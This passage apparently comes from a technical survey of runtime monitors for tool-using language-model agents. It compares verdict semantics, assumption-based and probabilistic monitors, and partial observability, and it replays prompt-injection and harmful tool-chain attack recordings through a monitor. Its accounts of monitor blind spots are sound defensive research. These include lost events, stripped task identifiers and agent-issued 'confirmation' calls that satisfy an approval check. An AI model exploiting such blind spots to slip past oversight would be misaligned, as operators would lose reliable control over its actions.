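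If the agent had instead made every call from the fourth event on to the new database, the verdict would have been "presumably true" from the fifth event onwards, because the fourth event would still be a breakpoint but FG new would hold at every event after it. Morgenstern and colleagues prove that a run satisfies a persistence policy exactly when only finitely many of its prefixes get a bad verdict. In the case of the "or", once the agent has settled on the new database, FG new is true at every later event, so at most one more breakpoint can occur before the verdict stays good. Conversely, if the verdict stays good for ever, the breakpoint no longer moves, and one half of the "or" must have been true at every event after it.

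RV-LTL can also err in the opposite direction at every event. Morgenstern and colleagues give the example of a system that promptly answers two kinds of request, but a new request of one kind always arrives as the system answers the other. One request is always open, so the verdict stays "presumably false" even though the system answers every request.

Agents that renew their credentials can easily produce this pattern. Suppose the agent may hold two credentials, A and B, and always opens one before closing the other so that it never loses access. The policy consists of P3 for A and P3 for B, joined by "and":

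| After the event | Credentials open | RV-LTL | With the repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *open A* | A | presumably false | presumably false |
| 2. *open B* | A and B | presumably false | presumably false |
| 3. *close A* | B | presumably false | presumably true |
| 4. *open A* | A and B | presumably false | presumably false |
| 5. *close B* | A | presumably false | presumably false |
| 6. *open B* | A and B | presumably false | presumably false |
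| 7. *close A* | B | presumably false | presumably true |

The repaired verdict comes from negating the policy, which gives "A stays open for ever or B does". This is a persistence policy with an "or", so the breakpoint rule applies. The negation is presumably true only while the same credential has been open at every event since the last breakpoint. At the third event the agent closes A, and B was not yet open at the first event, so the negation fails and the policy gets the good verdict. The good verdict then returns every four events. It should keep returning on a compliant run because the policy is a recurrence policy.

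Running one monitor per credential would also solve this case, because each verdict would change independently. It would not help with the migration, where the company needs a verdict on the "or" condition as a whole.

The two versions of "next" cause a similar problem. GX report requires every event after the first to be a report. With the strong next, RV-LTL outputs "presumably false" after every event, even if the agent has sent nothing but reports, because X report fails at the last position. With the weak next, FLTL makes FX report true on every finite trace, even one with no reports. Morgenstern and colleagues keep a single next operator whose value at the end of the trace depends on its context. It counts as true inside G and false inside F. P4 therefore gets the same verdicts as with the weak next, which do not reveal a credential abandoned at the end of a session.

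The repair does not extend to all of LTL with a single verdict. A policy that mixes recurrence and persistence must first be rewritten as several clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a persistence policy, a recurrence policy, or two such policies joined by "or". Every LTL policy has an equivalent in this form. The monitor then gives each clause its own verdict, with five possible values, so a policy with four clauses produces four verdicts at every event. Morgenstern and colleagues suspect that this many values are unavoidable, but leave the question open. An operator would probably find so many verdicts hard to read, though most rules that companies write for agents would need only one or two clauses.

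### Splitting off the part that can be settled

A monitor can avoid some of the confusion by separating the part of a policy that LTL3 can decide from the rest. A theorem by Amjad and colleagues shows that this split always exists, because every policy is the union of a guarantee policy and a policy without good prefixes. The guarantee policy contains the satisfying traces that have a good prefix, and the other policy contains the remaining satisfying traces.

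For (GF report) ∨ (X approve), the guarantee part is X approve. If the second event is not an approval, that part has permanently failed. A monitor could show this failure as final and give a separate recurrence verdict for the reports. RV-LTL would show only one provisional verdict, without indicating that its meaning had changed.

Splitting P5 into its safety part, P1, and its liveness part, P3, has the same advantage. After the approval, an operator would see that P1 is true and that, while a credential is open, P3 is presumably false, whereas RV-LTL reports only that P5 is presumably false.

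Amjad and colleagues call an infinite trace unmonitorable for a policy if it has neither a good nor a bad prefix. Provisional verdicts matter most on these traces, because no final verdict will ever replace them. Splitting the policy shows which verdicts these are and requires no new semantics. It doesn't improve them, however, because no prefix can decide GF report even when it is monitored on its own.

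### Comparing a wait with earlier waits

None of these methods takes into account how the agent has behaved so far. Bartocci and colleagues start from an example where past behaviour seems plainly relevant. A system has answered each earlier request after exactly two steps, and the trace ends just after a new request. RV-LTL outputs "presumably false", although the earlier answers suggest that this request will be answered too.

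Their counting semantics assigns two numbers to each position of the trace: the fewest further events needed to show that the formula holds, and the fewest needed to show that it fails. In place of either number, ∞ means that only an infinite continuation could show that outcome, and a dash means that no continuation could.

With credentials in place of requests, their example becomes *open, other, close, open, other, close, open*. For the formula open → F close, the first event gets the pair (2, –) because the close comes two events later, after which the formula can no longer fail at this position. The fourth event gets the same pair. The seventh gets (1, ∞) because the close could come at the eighth event at the earliest, and only an infinite run without a close would make the formula fail.

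The monitor then compares the pending wait with the waits that the agent has already completed. If at least one completed wait was as long as the pending one, it predicts success. If all of them were shorter, it predicts failure. Here is what happens if the agent goes on with other work:

| After the event | Earliest possible close, counted from *open* | Longest completed wait | Counting semantics | RV-LTL |
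|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7. *open* | 1 event | 2 events | presumably true | presumably false |
| 8. *other* | 2 events | 2 events | presumably true | presumably false |
| 9. *other* | 3 events | 2 events | presumably false | presumably false |

In effect, the monitor takes its deadline from the agent's own record, so nobody has to choose a number. The verdict changes at the ninth event, when the agent has taken longer than ever before.

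When there is no completed wait to compare with, the monitor evaluates the smaller parts of the formula. If this gives no prediction either, it outputs "inconclusive", the semantics' fifth verdict, because there is no evidence in either direction. RV-LTL would assign these cases one of its two provisional verdicts.

The counting semantics also deals with the earlier failures reasonably well. On the run that alternates between reports and other work, the verdict on GF report is "presumably true" from the third event onwards. For two interleaved kinds of request, Bartocci and colleagues get "presumably true", because each kind has a good record. They also test a policy like the one for the migration, under which a value must eventually stop changing. The verdict is "presumably false" on a trace where the value switches every two events, and "presumably true" on one where it stays the same for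 the last four events.

Relying on the record has odd consequences, however. Bartocci and colleagues include a pair of traces for a policy of the form GF p, which can be read as GF report:

- After *other, other, report, other, other*, the verdict is "presumably true".
- After *report, other, report, other, other*, the verdict is "presumably false".

The second agent has sent one more report but gets the worse verdict. In the first trace, the agent has already made its operator wait two events for a report, so the monitor treats another two-event wait as normal. In the second, the longest completed wait was one event, so a two-event wait exceeds it. The monitor therefore allows less time to an agent that has answered promptly, and a single very long wait early in a run would make the monitor accept long waits for the rest of that run. This is a weakness when monitoring credentials, because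 an operator would most want to watch the agent that once kept a key for a thousand events.

Equivalent formulas can also get different verdicts. Bartocci and colleagues compare three formulas for the same policy, given here with reports and approvals in place of the original symbols: G(F report ∨ F approve), GF(report ∨ approve) and (GF report) ∨ (GF approve). On a trace in which one of the two events occurs at every second position, the first two formulas get the verdict "presumably false" and the last gets "presumably true". Bartocci and colleagues call the first verdict counterintuitive and explain that the prediction for one half of the formula outweighs the prediction for the other.

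They claim that their verdicts follow human intuition closely. Their evidence is ten pairs of formula and trace that they selected themselves. LTL3 is inconclusive on all ten, so the counting semantics is more informative on them, but ten chosen examples can't show how often its predictions come true.

### Reporting the degree of a violation

Robust LTL addresses a different complaint, that a final "false" treats a single lapse and constant misconduct alike. It replaces the two truth values of LTL with four bits. For a policy of the form G p, the bits stand for four requirements, each weaker than the one before:

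- G p: p always holds.
- FG p: p holds for ever from some point on.
- GF p: p holds infinitely often.
- F p: p holds at least once.

An infinite trace on which p fails once and then always holds has the value 0111. If p alternates between failing and holding forever, the value is 0011. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* adapts these values to finite prefixes by applying the LTL3 rule to each bit, so that each bit is 1, 0 or "?".

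Suppose the policy is that the agent never deletes anything, G ¬delete, and the agent produces *other, delete, other*:

| After the event | G ¬delete | FG ¬delete | GF ¬delete | F ¬delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no event yet) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 1. *other* | ? | ? | ? | 1 |
| 2. *delete* | 0 | ? | ? | 1 |
| 3. *other* | 0 | ? | ? | 1 |

An LTL3 monitor outputs "false" at the second event and gives no further information. The robust monitor outputs 0??1, so the operator can see that the agent has broken the strict rule but may still satisfy a weaker one. In the paper's example, a drone must remain stable throughout its flight but wobbles during take-off. The drone violates the strict requirement at once, and when it becomes stable, the monitor's output also shows that it has met the weakest one.

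The two middle bits depend on what happens in the long run, so no prefix can determine them for this policy. An agent that deletes once and never again gets the same verdict, 0??1, as an agent that deletes at every second event forever. A monitor meant to measure the degree of a violation therefore can't distinguish one deletion from deletions that never stop.

Robust LTL is more helpful for rules that depend on a condition. Suppose the agent must log every result if the database answers every call. In ordinary LTL, a single unanswered call makes the condition false and the whole rule true, so the agent may stop logging altogether. In robust LTL, one failed call lowers the condition only to 0111, and the rule still holds fully only if the agent logs every result from some point on.

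*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* repeats Bauer and colleagues' study of common specification patterns, using a prototype that constructs robust monitors for the same formulas. It counts how many of the formulas are monitorable, meaning that no prefix rules out an informative verdict later. Under LTL3, 44% of the formulas are not monitorable, but all of them are monitorable under the robust semantics. A robust verdict can also improve up to four times during a run, whereas an LTL3 verdict changes at most once.

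These numbers are less impressive than they look. P3 has the same form as one of the patterns, and its first bit represents P3 itself, which no prefix can settle. Since all the formulas passed, the test can't have required every bit to receive a value. For P3, one bit may be enough. By the definition, the last bit becomes 1 as soon as the agent produces any event other than *open*, and the other three remain "?" for ever. The output is then ???1, whether the agent closes all its credentials or none.

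The verdict for GF report is hardly more useful. It changes from ???? to ???1 at the first report and never changes again, so it does not show whether the agent is still reporting. For the migration policy, the output is ??11 before the agent makes any calls, and it never changes. The paper also proves that some policies are monitorable under LTL3 but not under the robust semantics, so robust monitoring complements the older method but can't simply replace it.

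### What no prefix can show

Suppose the database agent has opened a thousand credentials, closed each within two events, and now opens another. RV-LTL outputs "presumably false" for P3, and the counting semantics outputs "presumably true". Under the recurrence reading, there was a good verdict one event ago, and the robust monitor outputs ???1. The agent may close this credential two events later or never close it, but the prefix is the same either way. A monitor that computes its verdict from the prefix must give the same verdict in both cases, so any prediction it makes is wrong in one of them.

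The convergence theorems do not change this, because they set no limit on how long the verdict may be wrong. An agent could alternate between the two databases for a million calls and then settle, or use only the new one for a million calls and then start to alternate. The breakpoint rule eventually gives the right answer for both agents, but an operator who has to decide after a million calls would get the wrong answer for both.

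The counting semantics lacks even that property. An agent that reports forever but waits one event longer each time satisfies GF report. Yet each wait eventually exceeds all earlier ones, so the verdict keeps returning to "presumably false". No one can tell from the trace alone whether such an agent is slowing down or about to stop reporting altogether.

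## Using assumptions and predictions about the agent's future

An engineer usually knows more about the system than the trace shows. For example, a credential service may refuse certain requests, or the program that runs the agent may always perform certain steps in the same order. LTL3 verdicts don't use this knowledge. They depend on every conceivable continuation of the trace, including those that the surrounding software makes impossible. For P3 (the agent eventually closes every credential it opens), the verdict may still be "?" only because of impossible continuations, and a monitor that excludes them can give a final verdict.

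### Leaving out impossible continuations

*Runtime Verification with Predictive Semantics* (Zhang, Leucker and Dong, 2012) takes the extra knowledge from the code of the monitored program. A static analysis, which examines code without running it, finds events that must come next at a given point. The monitor adds these events to the prefix and outputs the LTL3 verdict on the longer trace. Suppose the program around the database agent automatically sends a report after every deletion. After *other, open, approve, delete*, the next event must be *report*, so the verdict on P2 (a report at some point) becomes true at the deletion, one event earlier than in LTL3. This analysis can be applied to the program that executes a language model's tool calls, which is ordinary code, but not to the model itself.

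Leucker, in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, replaces the single predicted sequence with a system model, which is a set of infinite traces that the system might produce. For a prefix u and a policy φ, the predictive verdict is

- true, if uw satisfies φ for every w such that uw belongs to the system model;
- false, if uw violates φ for every such w;
- "?", in all other cases.

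The system model must contain every trace that the system can produce, though it may contain others. If one were missing, the monitor could output "false" on a run that goes on to satisfy the policy. When the system model contains all conceivable traces, the definition is simply LTL3. When it contains exactly the traces that the system can produce, the verdict before the first event shows whether every run satisfies the policy, so computing it amounts to model checking and takes as much computation. An engineer can choose a system model anywhere between these extremes. To build the monitor, Leucker runs the system model side by side with each of the two Büchi automata and then continues as for LTL3. The result can be exponentially larger than the system model and doubly exponentially larger than the policy.

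If the system does something that the system model excludes, the conditions for "true" and "false" in this definition both hold, because no w keeps uw inside the model and so neither condition has a counterexample. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) therefore treats the system model as an assumption that a run may break. Its monitor has four verdicts: true under the assumption, false under the assumption, "?", and "out of model", which means that no trace allowed by the assumption begins with this prefix. The assumption can be a detailed description of the system or a single rule.

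### A shutdown that settles P3

Suppose the trace of the database agent also records when an operator shuts the agent down, as a new event, *shutdown*. The credential service accepts requests only from a running agent, so the engineer assumes that no credential can be closed after a shutdown: G(shutdown → G ¬close). Other events may still follow, because a clean-up program finishes the agent's work. In one run, the agent opens a credential and the operator shuts it down too early:

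| After the event | P3 in LTL3 | P3 under the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *open* | ? | ? |
| 2. *other* | ? | ? |
| 3. *shutdown* | ? | false |
| 4. *other* | ? | false |
| 5. *close* | ? | out of model |

At the third event, LTL3 still counts continuations in which the credential gets closed. The assumption excludes these, so every remaining continuation violates P3 and the monitor reports "false", which LTL3 can never do for this violation.

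The *close* at the fifth event contradicts the assumption. The monitor withdraws "false" and outputs "out of model" from then on, rather than switching to "true" or back to "?". The operator can infer from this output that the rule about the credential service was wrong and that the earlier alarm is no longer justified. For two events, though, the operator had an alarm about a credential that was about to be closed.

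If the agent had closed its credential before the shutdown, the verdict would have stayed "?", because the clean-up program could open another one. If we also assume that nobody can open a credential after a shutdown, P3 becomes true at the shutdown. Every run with a shutdown then gets a final verdict on P3, while a run without one keeps "?" for ever.

Cimatti and colleagues implemented their method in NuRV, a tool that extends an existing model checker. After each event, NuRV updates two sets of states. One represents the ways the run could still satisfy the policy without breaking the assumption, and the other represents the ways it could still violate the policy. The shutdown empties the first set, so the verdict is "false". The late *close* empties the second set as well, so the verdict becomes "out of model".

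If the assumption is an LTL formula K and the trace shows every event, two ordinary LTL3 monitors, one for K → P3 and one for K ∧ P3, are enough to get the same four verdicts. When the first returns true, no continuation allowed by K violates P3. When the second returns false, no continuation allowed by K satisfies P3. If both happen, K allows no continuation at all and the run is out of model. If neither happens, the verdict is "?".

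Leucker's predictive monitor agrees with the monitor for K → φ alone on "true" but not on "false", although Cimatti and colleagues write that the two coincide in this setting. After *open, other, shutdown*, a *close* would make K false and the implication true, so an LTL3 monitor for K → P3 outputs "?" and misses the violation.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a related system that uses assumptions more cautiously. It pairs each rule for the agent with an assumption about the agent's environment. The agent fails a contract once no continuation can satisfy the rule, unless the run has already permanently violated the assumption, in which case the contract no longer applies. The assumption does not rule out any continuations, so with P3 as the rule, the contract would still be active after the shutdown, and the agent would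 fail it only when the session ended without a *close*. This makes the alarm later, but a late *close* cannot prove it wrong.

### Starting again after a violation

A monitor gives no new information after it reaches "true" or "false", although the agent may keep running for days. Cimatti and colleagues therefore let the operator reset the monitor, which then evaluates the policy from the current event onwards but keeps its record of earlier events.

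They illustrate this with a policy that an event never occurs and an assumption that it occurs at most once. For the database agent, the policy could be G ¬delete and the assumption could be that the server permits only one deletion per session. A deletion makes the policy false. Suppose the operator then restores the records and resets the monitor at the next event, which is *other*. The verdict is now "true", because the agent has used up its only deletion. A monitor restarted from scratch would output "?", because it would have no record of the first deletion. If a second deletion does occur, the run is out of model.

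### Verdicts gained with NuRV

To measure the benefit, Cimatti and colleagues built monitors for 55 common specification patterns, with and without the assumption that an event s occurs in at most two separate stretches. The assumption made eight unmonitorable patterns monitorable, including G(p → F s), which has the same form as P3. Once the second stretch of s is over, any further p is a violation, because the required s can no longer occur.

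Cimatti and colleagues also ran each pair of monitors on 500 random traces of 50 states. The assumption led to earlier verdicts for fifteen patterns, and for five of these it did so in more than 50 traces. The largest effects they plot are earlier verdicts in 372 and 288 of the 500 traces, both for policies that require a response to a request during a certain phase of the run.

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of assumption. A limit on s helps with policies that require s, and all the random traces obeyed that limit. Cimatti and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may look artificial, so they add a model of a factory. Bottles move along a belt past two filling positions to a third position, where each bottle must contain both ingredients. In one run, a hidden fault at state 4 leaves a bottle without its first ingredient. An ordinary monitor outputs "false" at state 10, when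 the bottle reaches the last position. The monitor with the factory model does so at state 6, because in that model no later position can supply the missing ingredient. They found this run by using a model checker to search for a case where the two monitors differ, so it shows that an early warning is possible but not how often one occurs.

The factory model is credible because belts and bottles behave predictably. Comparable rules exist for the tools and services around a language-model agent, such as the credential service, but nobody can write one that predicts which tool the model will call next.

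### Probabilities learned from past runs

What people can learn about the language model itself is mostly a matter of frequency. If an agent's logs show that it usually closes its credentials, this excludes no continuation, since the next run may be the exception. It can still give a probability. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate such probabilities for language-model agents. (An earlier version had the name Pro2Guard.)

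A domain expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and a recorded run becomes a sequence of states. ProbGuard counts the transitions between states and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If the logs contain n transitions out of a state and m of them lead to a particular next state, the estimated probability is (m + 1)/(n + k), where k is the number of possible next states. Adding one to each count keeps the estimate above zero for transitions that are possible but absent from the logs.

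The policies have the form "never reach an unsafe state". P3 does not fit, because no single state violates it, but "never shut down with a credential open" does. Suppose the logs of the database agent contain 100 transitions from each of two states:

| Current state | No credential open next | Credential open next | Shutdown next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential open | 60 | 30 | 10 (safe) |
| Credential open | 27 | 70 | 3 (unsafe) |

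Let x be the probability of an unsafe shutdown when no credential is open, and y the probability when one is. Leaving out the added ones for simplicity, the table gives two equations:

- x = 0.60x + 0.30y
- y = 0.27x + 0.70y + 0.03

The solution is x ≈ 0.23 and y ≈ 0.31, so the probability of staying safe is 77% without an open credential and 69% with one. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability is below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.7, it would intervene whenever the agent held an open credential. A program called PRISM calculates the probabilities. Because the chain never changes during a run, ProbGuard can store the result for each state and look it up.

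Policies with a deadline, such as P4, need a countdown as part of the state. An *open* starts the countdown, a *close* cancels it, and the state becomes unsafe if the countdown runs out.

Long-running agents raise a problem that these examples don't show. If the agent never shuts down safely, and the unsafe state is reachable from every other state, a finite Markov chain eventually reaches it with probability 1. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore zero from the start, even for a careful agent. The engineer has to ask about a limited period instead, such as the next hundred events. Wang and colleagues allow for such a limit, but someone must again choose a number.

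### What ProbGuard prevented

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long surpassed. They learned a chain for each task from 30 runs. When the probability of staying safe fell below θ, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt. The last two columns follow from their results:

| Monitor | Unsafe | Task completed | Unsafe outcomes avoided | Completions lost |
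|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | | |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The strictest monitor avoids nearly all unsafe outcomes, but mainly because it stops most runs. Stopping 82% of runs at random would lose just as many completions and leave about 7% of runs unsafe, compared with 2.6% under this monitor. The predictions therefore account for only part of the 94% reduction in unsafe outcomes. The warning balances safety and completion much better, since the agent can change its plan and carry on.

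Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. There they measured how long before a violation the monitor raised its alarm, and how often it raised one on safe drives:

| Threshold | Warning before a violation, in seven scenarios | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
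| θ = 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The monitor gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, at a threshold where it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The household results include no false-alarm rate, so they don't show how many of the stopped runs would have ended safely.

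### When the agent no longer matches the model

A verdict under an assumption is only as reliable as the assumption, and a learned probability depends on several, including that the logs are large enough. In the database example, if the logs had shown two unsafe shutdowns instead of three, and one more *close*, the estimated probability of staying safe with an open credential would have been 78% instead of 69%, and the monitor would not have intervened. Wang and colleagues calculate that getting within 10 percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving system, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household agent. They used 30 for each. They explain that they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data, not to certify it. The household results give some evidence that it is useful, because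 even rough probability estimates led to fewer unsafe outcomes.

More data would not help if the states leave out something important. In the database example, the monitor gives the same 69% whether the agent opened its credential one event ago or five hundred events ago, although after five hundred events the agent may well have lost track of it. An engineer can add a condition such as "open for more than fifty events", but each new condition can double the number of states and so requires more runs. Wang and colleagues name this dependence on history as a main threat to their results and say that their calculation of the required sample does not cover it.

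The agent may also change if a company replaces the language model, rewrites the prompt or assigns a new kind of task. The old counts then describe the earlier agent. ProbGuard collects its runs before deployment and does not update the chain afterwards. Wang and colleagues learned a chain for each household task, so their results do not show how well a chain works on other tasks. The monitor's own warnings also change the agent's behaviour, and the logs do not capture this because they were recorded without warnings.

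NuRV reports a broken assumption as soon as an event contradicts it. A single event rarely contradicts a learned chain, because the chain gives every possible transition some probability. An engineer could instead look for runs that the chain makes very unlikely. In the example, the agent keeps an open credential for another event with probability 0.7, so the probability that it does so twenty times in a row is less than 0.1%. If this happened repeatedly after an update, the chain would no longer fit the agent. This check needs many events, and the agent may do damage before there are enough.

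Ferrando defends prediction by arguing that a monitor can discard an unreliable forecast and return to its classical verdicts, so a bad forecast never affects correctness. He also mentions methods that estimate how uncertain a prediction becomes when the data change. The fallback protects the LTL3 verdicts if the monitor computes and displays them separately. It gives less protection to an operator who relies on the forecast, because someone must first notice that the forecast has become unreliable. Wang and colleagues suggest updating the chain during operation, which would help with gradual changes. After a sudden change, the chain would at first still be based mostly on old runs.

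When the company installs a new language model in the database agent, it should therefore treat the two kinds of knowledge differently. The rule that no credential can be closed after a shutdown is about the credential service, so it holds as long as that service stays the same. The estimate of 69% is about the old language model, so the company should stop using that estimate until it has logged enough runs of the new model.

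## What an agent's trace shows the monitor

The verdicts so far depend on the monitor reading every event and knowing what kind of event it is. Neither is certain with a language-model agent, which may run a script whose effects never appear in the log or call a tool whose name reveals little about what it does. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) list two sources of uncertainty: the monitor has only a finite prefix of the trace, and it typically observes only some of the system's actions. Later events can resolve uncertainty about how the trace continues, but they often cannot show what an unseen event was.

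### Events missing from the trace

Suppose the database agent produces three events, the second gets lost, and the monitor receives *other, delete*. P1 (no deletion before an approval) is true if the lost event was an approval and false otherwise. A monitor that treats the trace as complete outputs "false", which may be a false alarm. If the third event is an approval instead, the same monitor outputs "true", although the lost event may have been a deletion. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns of both errors.

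According to *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019), a monitor can still give sound verdicts if it knows where the gaps are. For P1, it can track every state its finite-state machine might be in. After the lost event, P1 may be true, false or still open. No later event can leave only "true" or only "false" possible, so the monitor can never give a final verdict on P1. A gap after the approval doesn't affect the verdict, because P1 is already true.

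Partial knowledge of the lost event also helps. If a backup shows that no records disappeared during the gap, the lost event was not a deletion, and a later approval makes P1 true.

### When an observation is sufficient

Engineers also withhold information from monitors on purpose, for example to keep passwords and customer data out of them. AgenticRV, Ferrando's system for connecting monitors to agents, selects and converts the events separately for each monitor. Ferrando therefore gives a condition for whether a monitor still receives enough. Let obs(u) be what the monitor receives when the agent produces the prefix u, and let b(u) be the correct verdict on u. The observation is sufficient if, for all prefixes u and v that can occur in the deployment,

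obs(u) = obs(v) implies b(u) = b(v).

Ferrando proves that an exact monitor exists if and only if any two runs that look the same to the monitor deserve the same verdict. If two runs look the same but deserve different verdicts, any monitor gives both the same output and is wrong about one of them. If the condition holds, all runs that produce a given sequence share one verdict, so the monitor can output that verdict when it receives the sequence. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) states the same result for both complete runs and single decisions within a run.

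The condition fails easily when an agent works on several tasks. Suppose the database agent has two clean-up tasks, A and B, and the policy forbids any deletion for a task before an approval for that same task. To simplify the input, an engineer drops the task identifier:

| What the agent does | What the monitor receives | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *approve A, delete A* | *approve, delete* | ? |
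| *approve A, delete B* | *approve, delete* | false |

The correct verdict on the upper run is "?" because the agent may still delete records for task B without approval. A monitor without the identifier must either miss the violation in the lower run or raise a false alarm on the upper one. If the software guarantees that each trace contains only one task, the lower run cannot occur and the monitor does not need the identifier.

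Ferrando reproduced this confusion in working software. His test agent obtained approvals through one interface and sent incident reports through another, and each report needed an approval for its own incident. Of eight attempted reports, six broke this rule or a rule about the report's contents and destination. With the full trace, the monitors stopped all six and let the other two through. When he erased the incident identifier, a report on incident B passed because of an approval for incident A. When the monitor received only the events from the reporting interface, which included no approvals, it stopped both legitimate reports. Ferrando constructed the eight attempts himself, so the test does not show how often such mix-ups happen in practice.

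Leaving out seemingly irrelevant events can also change a verdict, because some policies count events. The run *open, other, other, other, close* violates P4, which requires the agent to close a credential within three events. If the engineer filters out *other* to save computing time, the monitor receives *open, close* and reports no violation.

### Verdicts for events the monitor cannot classify

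An event can also reach the monitor without revealing what happened. Alamdari and colleagues point out that a single output of a language model may only partly reveal whether a proposition in the policy is true. The component that labels events may therefore also have to use earlier exchanges.

Ordinary LTL monitors treat any proposition missing from an event as false, so they can give the wrong verdict when its truth value is unknown. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) gives the example of a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The monitor cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, so neither appears in its trace. It therefore treats the barrel as intact and outputs "true" for a policy about moving on from intact barrels, although the barrel has a cut.

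Their own monitor treats "false" and "not known" as different values. A continuation can therefore satisfy the policy, violate it, or leave it undefined, which means that missing information prevents the monitor from deciding. The monitor uses one automaton for each of these outcomes and gives six verdicts:

| Verdict | Can the policy still be satisfied, as far as the monitor can see? | Can it still be violated? | Can it end up undefined? |
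|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | no | no |
| false | no | yes | no |
| undefined | no | no | yes |
| unknown, but never violated | yes | no | yes |
| unknown, but never satisfied | no | yes | yes |
| ? | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose the database agent can also copy records, and the log of a script shows only that the script either copied records or deleted them. An approval follows:

| After the event | Ordinary monitor for P1 | Monitor with six verdicts |
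|---|---|---|
| 1. *copy or delete* | ? | unknown, but never satisfied |
| 2. *approve* | true | undefined |

If the script deleted records, the ordinary monitor's "true" is wrong. The other monitor outputs a final "undefined", and an operator who sees it knows that only checking the database can show whether the script deleted records. If the second event is an obvious deletion instead, both monitors output "false", because P1 fails whatever the script did.

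Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor outputs "true" or "false", a monitor with perfect information would give the same output. However, the method discards some useful information. If a policy forbids both copying and deleting, the script violates it whichever it does, but the monitor does not output "false" because it drops both propositions whenever one is true and the other false.

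A rational monitor can also obtain some of the missing information through extra checks. For the database agent, it could compare the records before and after a script runs. Each check uses part of a limited budget, so the monitor ranks the possible checks by how much their propositions matter to the policy. An "active" monitor chooses its checks once, while a "reactive" one chooses again after a fixed number of events. In one of the rover examples, the budget covers a check for radiation or a check for cuts, but not both at once. The reactive monitor detects a violation by checking for radiation first and cuts later, and would have missed it in the opposite order.

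To compare rankings, Ferrando and Malvone ran the monitor on 10,000 random formulas with 100 random traces each. The best ranking gave "undefined" in 1.7% of cases, compared with 3.0% for a baseline that treats all propositions alike. But the share of "true" and "false" verdicts hardly changed, from 45.1% to 45.3%, because the drop in "undefined" was mostly offset by a rise in "?". A sensible ranking might help more with real policies, but an experiment on random formulas and traces can't show that.

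### Recorded attacks replayed through a monitor

How much do existing recordings of language-model agents show a monitor? Kekatos and colleagues (October 2026) investigated this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using three collections:

- *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. In an attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email.
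- *STAC* (2025) contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but together do damage. Its attacks succeed 91.2% of the time on average.
- R-Judge contains 571 labelled records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe.

They replayed the recordings through MonPoly, a monitor whose policy language extends temporal logic with data and time limits. Their five generic policies each require an earlier approval for a type of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending information out, and operating or configuring a device. Each has the form G(delete → O approve). Because this condition depends only on the past, any mistake must come from the policy or the trace, not from events that haven't happened yet.

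A program turned tool calls into events by searching the tools' names for keywords. One STAC chain is `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The third call counts as an approval, so the monitor raises no alarm about the deletion. This is a miss, since every STAC chain is an attack. The agent made the confirmation call itself, and the call's name does not show whether any person agreed.

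| Recordings | Runs with an alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC chains, at the harmful last step | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Across 22 sets of recordings from different models, the policies caught between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and raised alarms on 16.7% to 34.8% of benign runs. The benign sample for GPT-4o is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is 22.0% to 37.8%.

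The alarm rate on benign runs matters most in practice, because most runs are benign. At these rates, if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, about 98% of the alarms would be false. Kekatos and colleagues accept that the policies are not fit for blocking actions and suggest using them to select runs for human review.

MonPoly, its formally verified version, an independently developed monitor and the team's own program all raised alarms on exactly 347 STAC chains, so the monitoring algorithm does not explain the missed cases. Most unsafe R-Judge records are unsafe because of what a text contains, such as bad advice or private data. No rule about the order of tool calls can detect that, so the alarm rate on these records is low.

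### When the alarms came

An alarm can prevent damage only if it comes before the harmful call takes effect:

| First alarm | AgentDojo, successful attacks | STAC chains |
|---|---|---|
| before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| at that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

Alarms on STAC come late because its chains are designed to end with the harmful step. On AgentDojo, the median warning came one tool call ahead, and the longest came 13 calls ahead.

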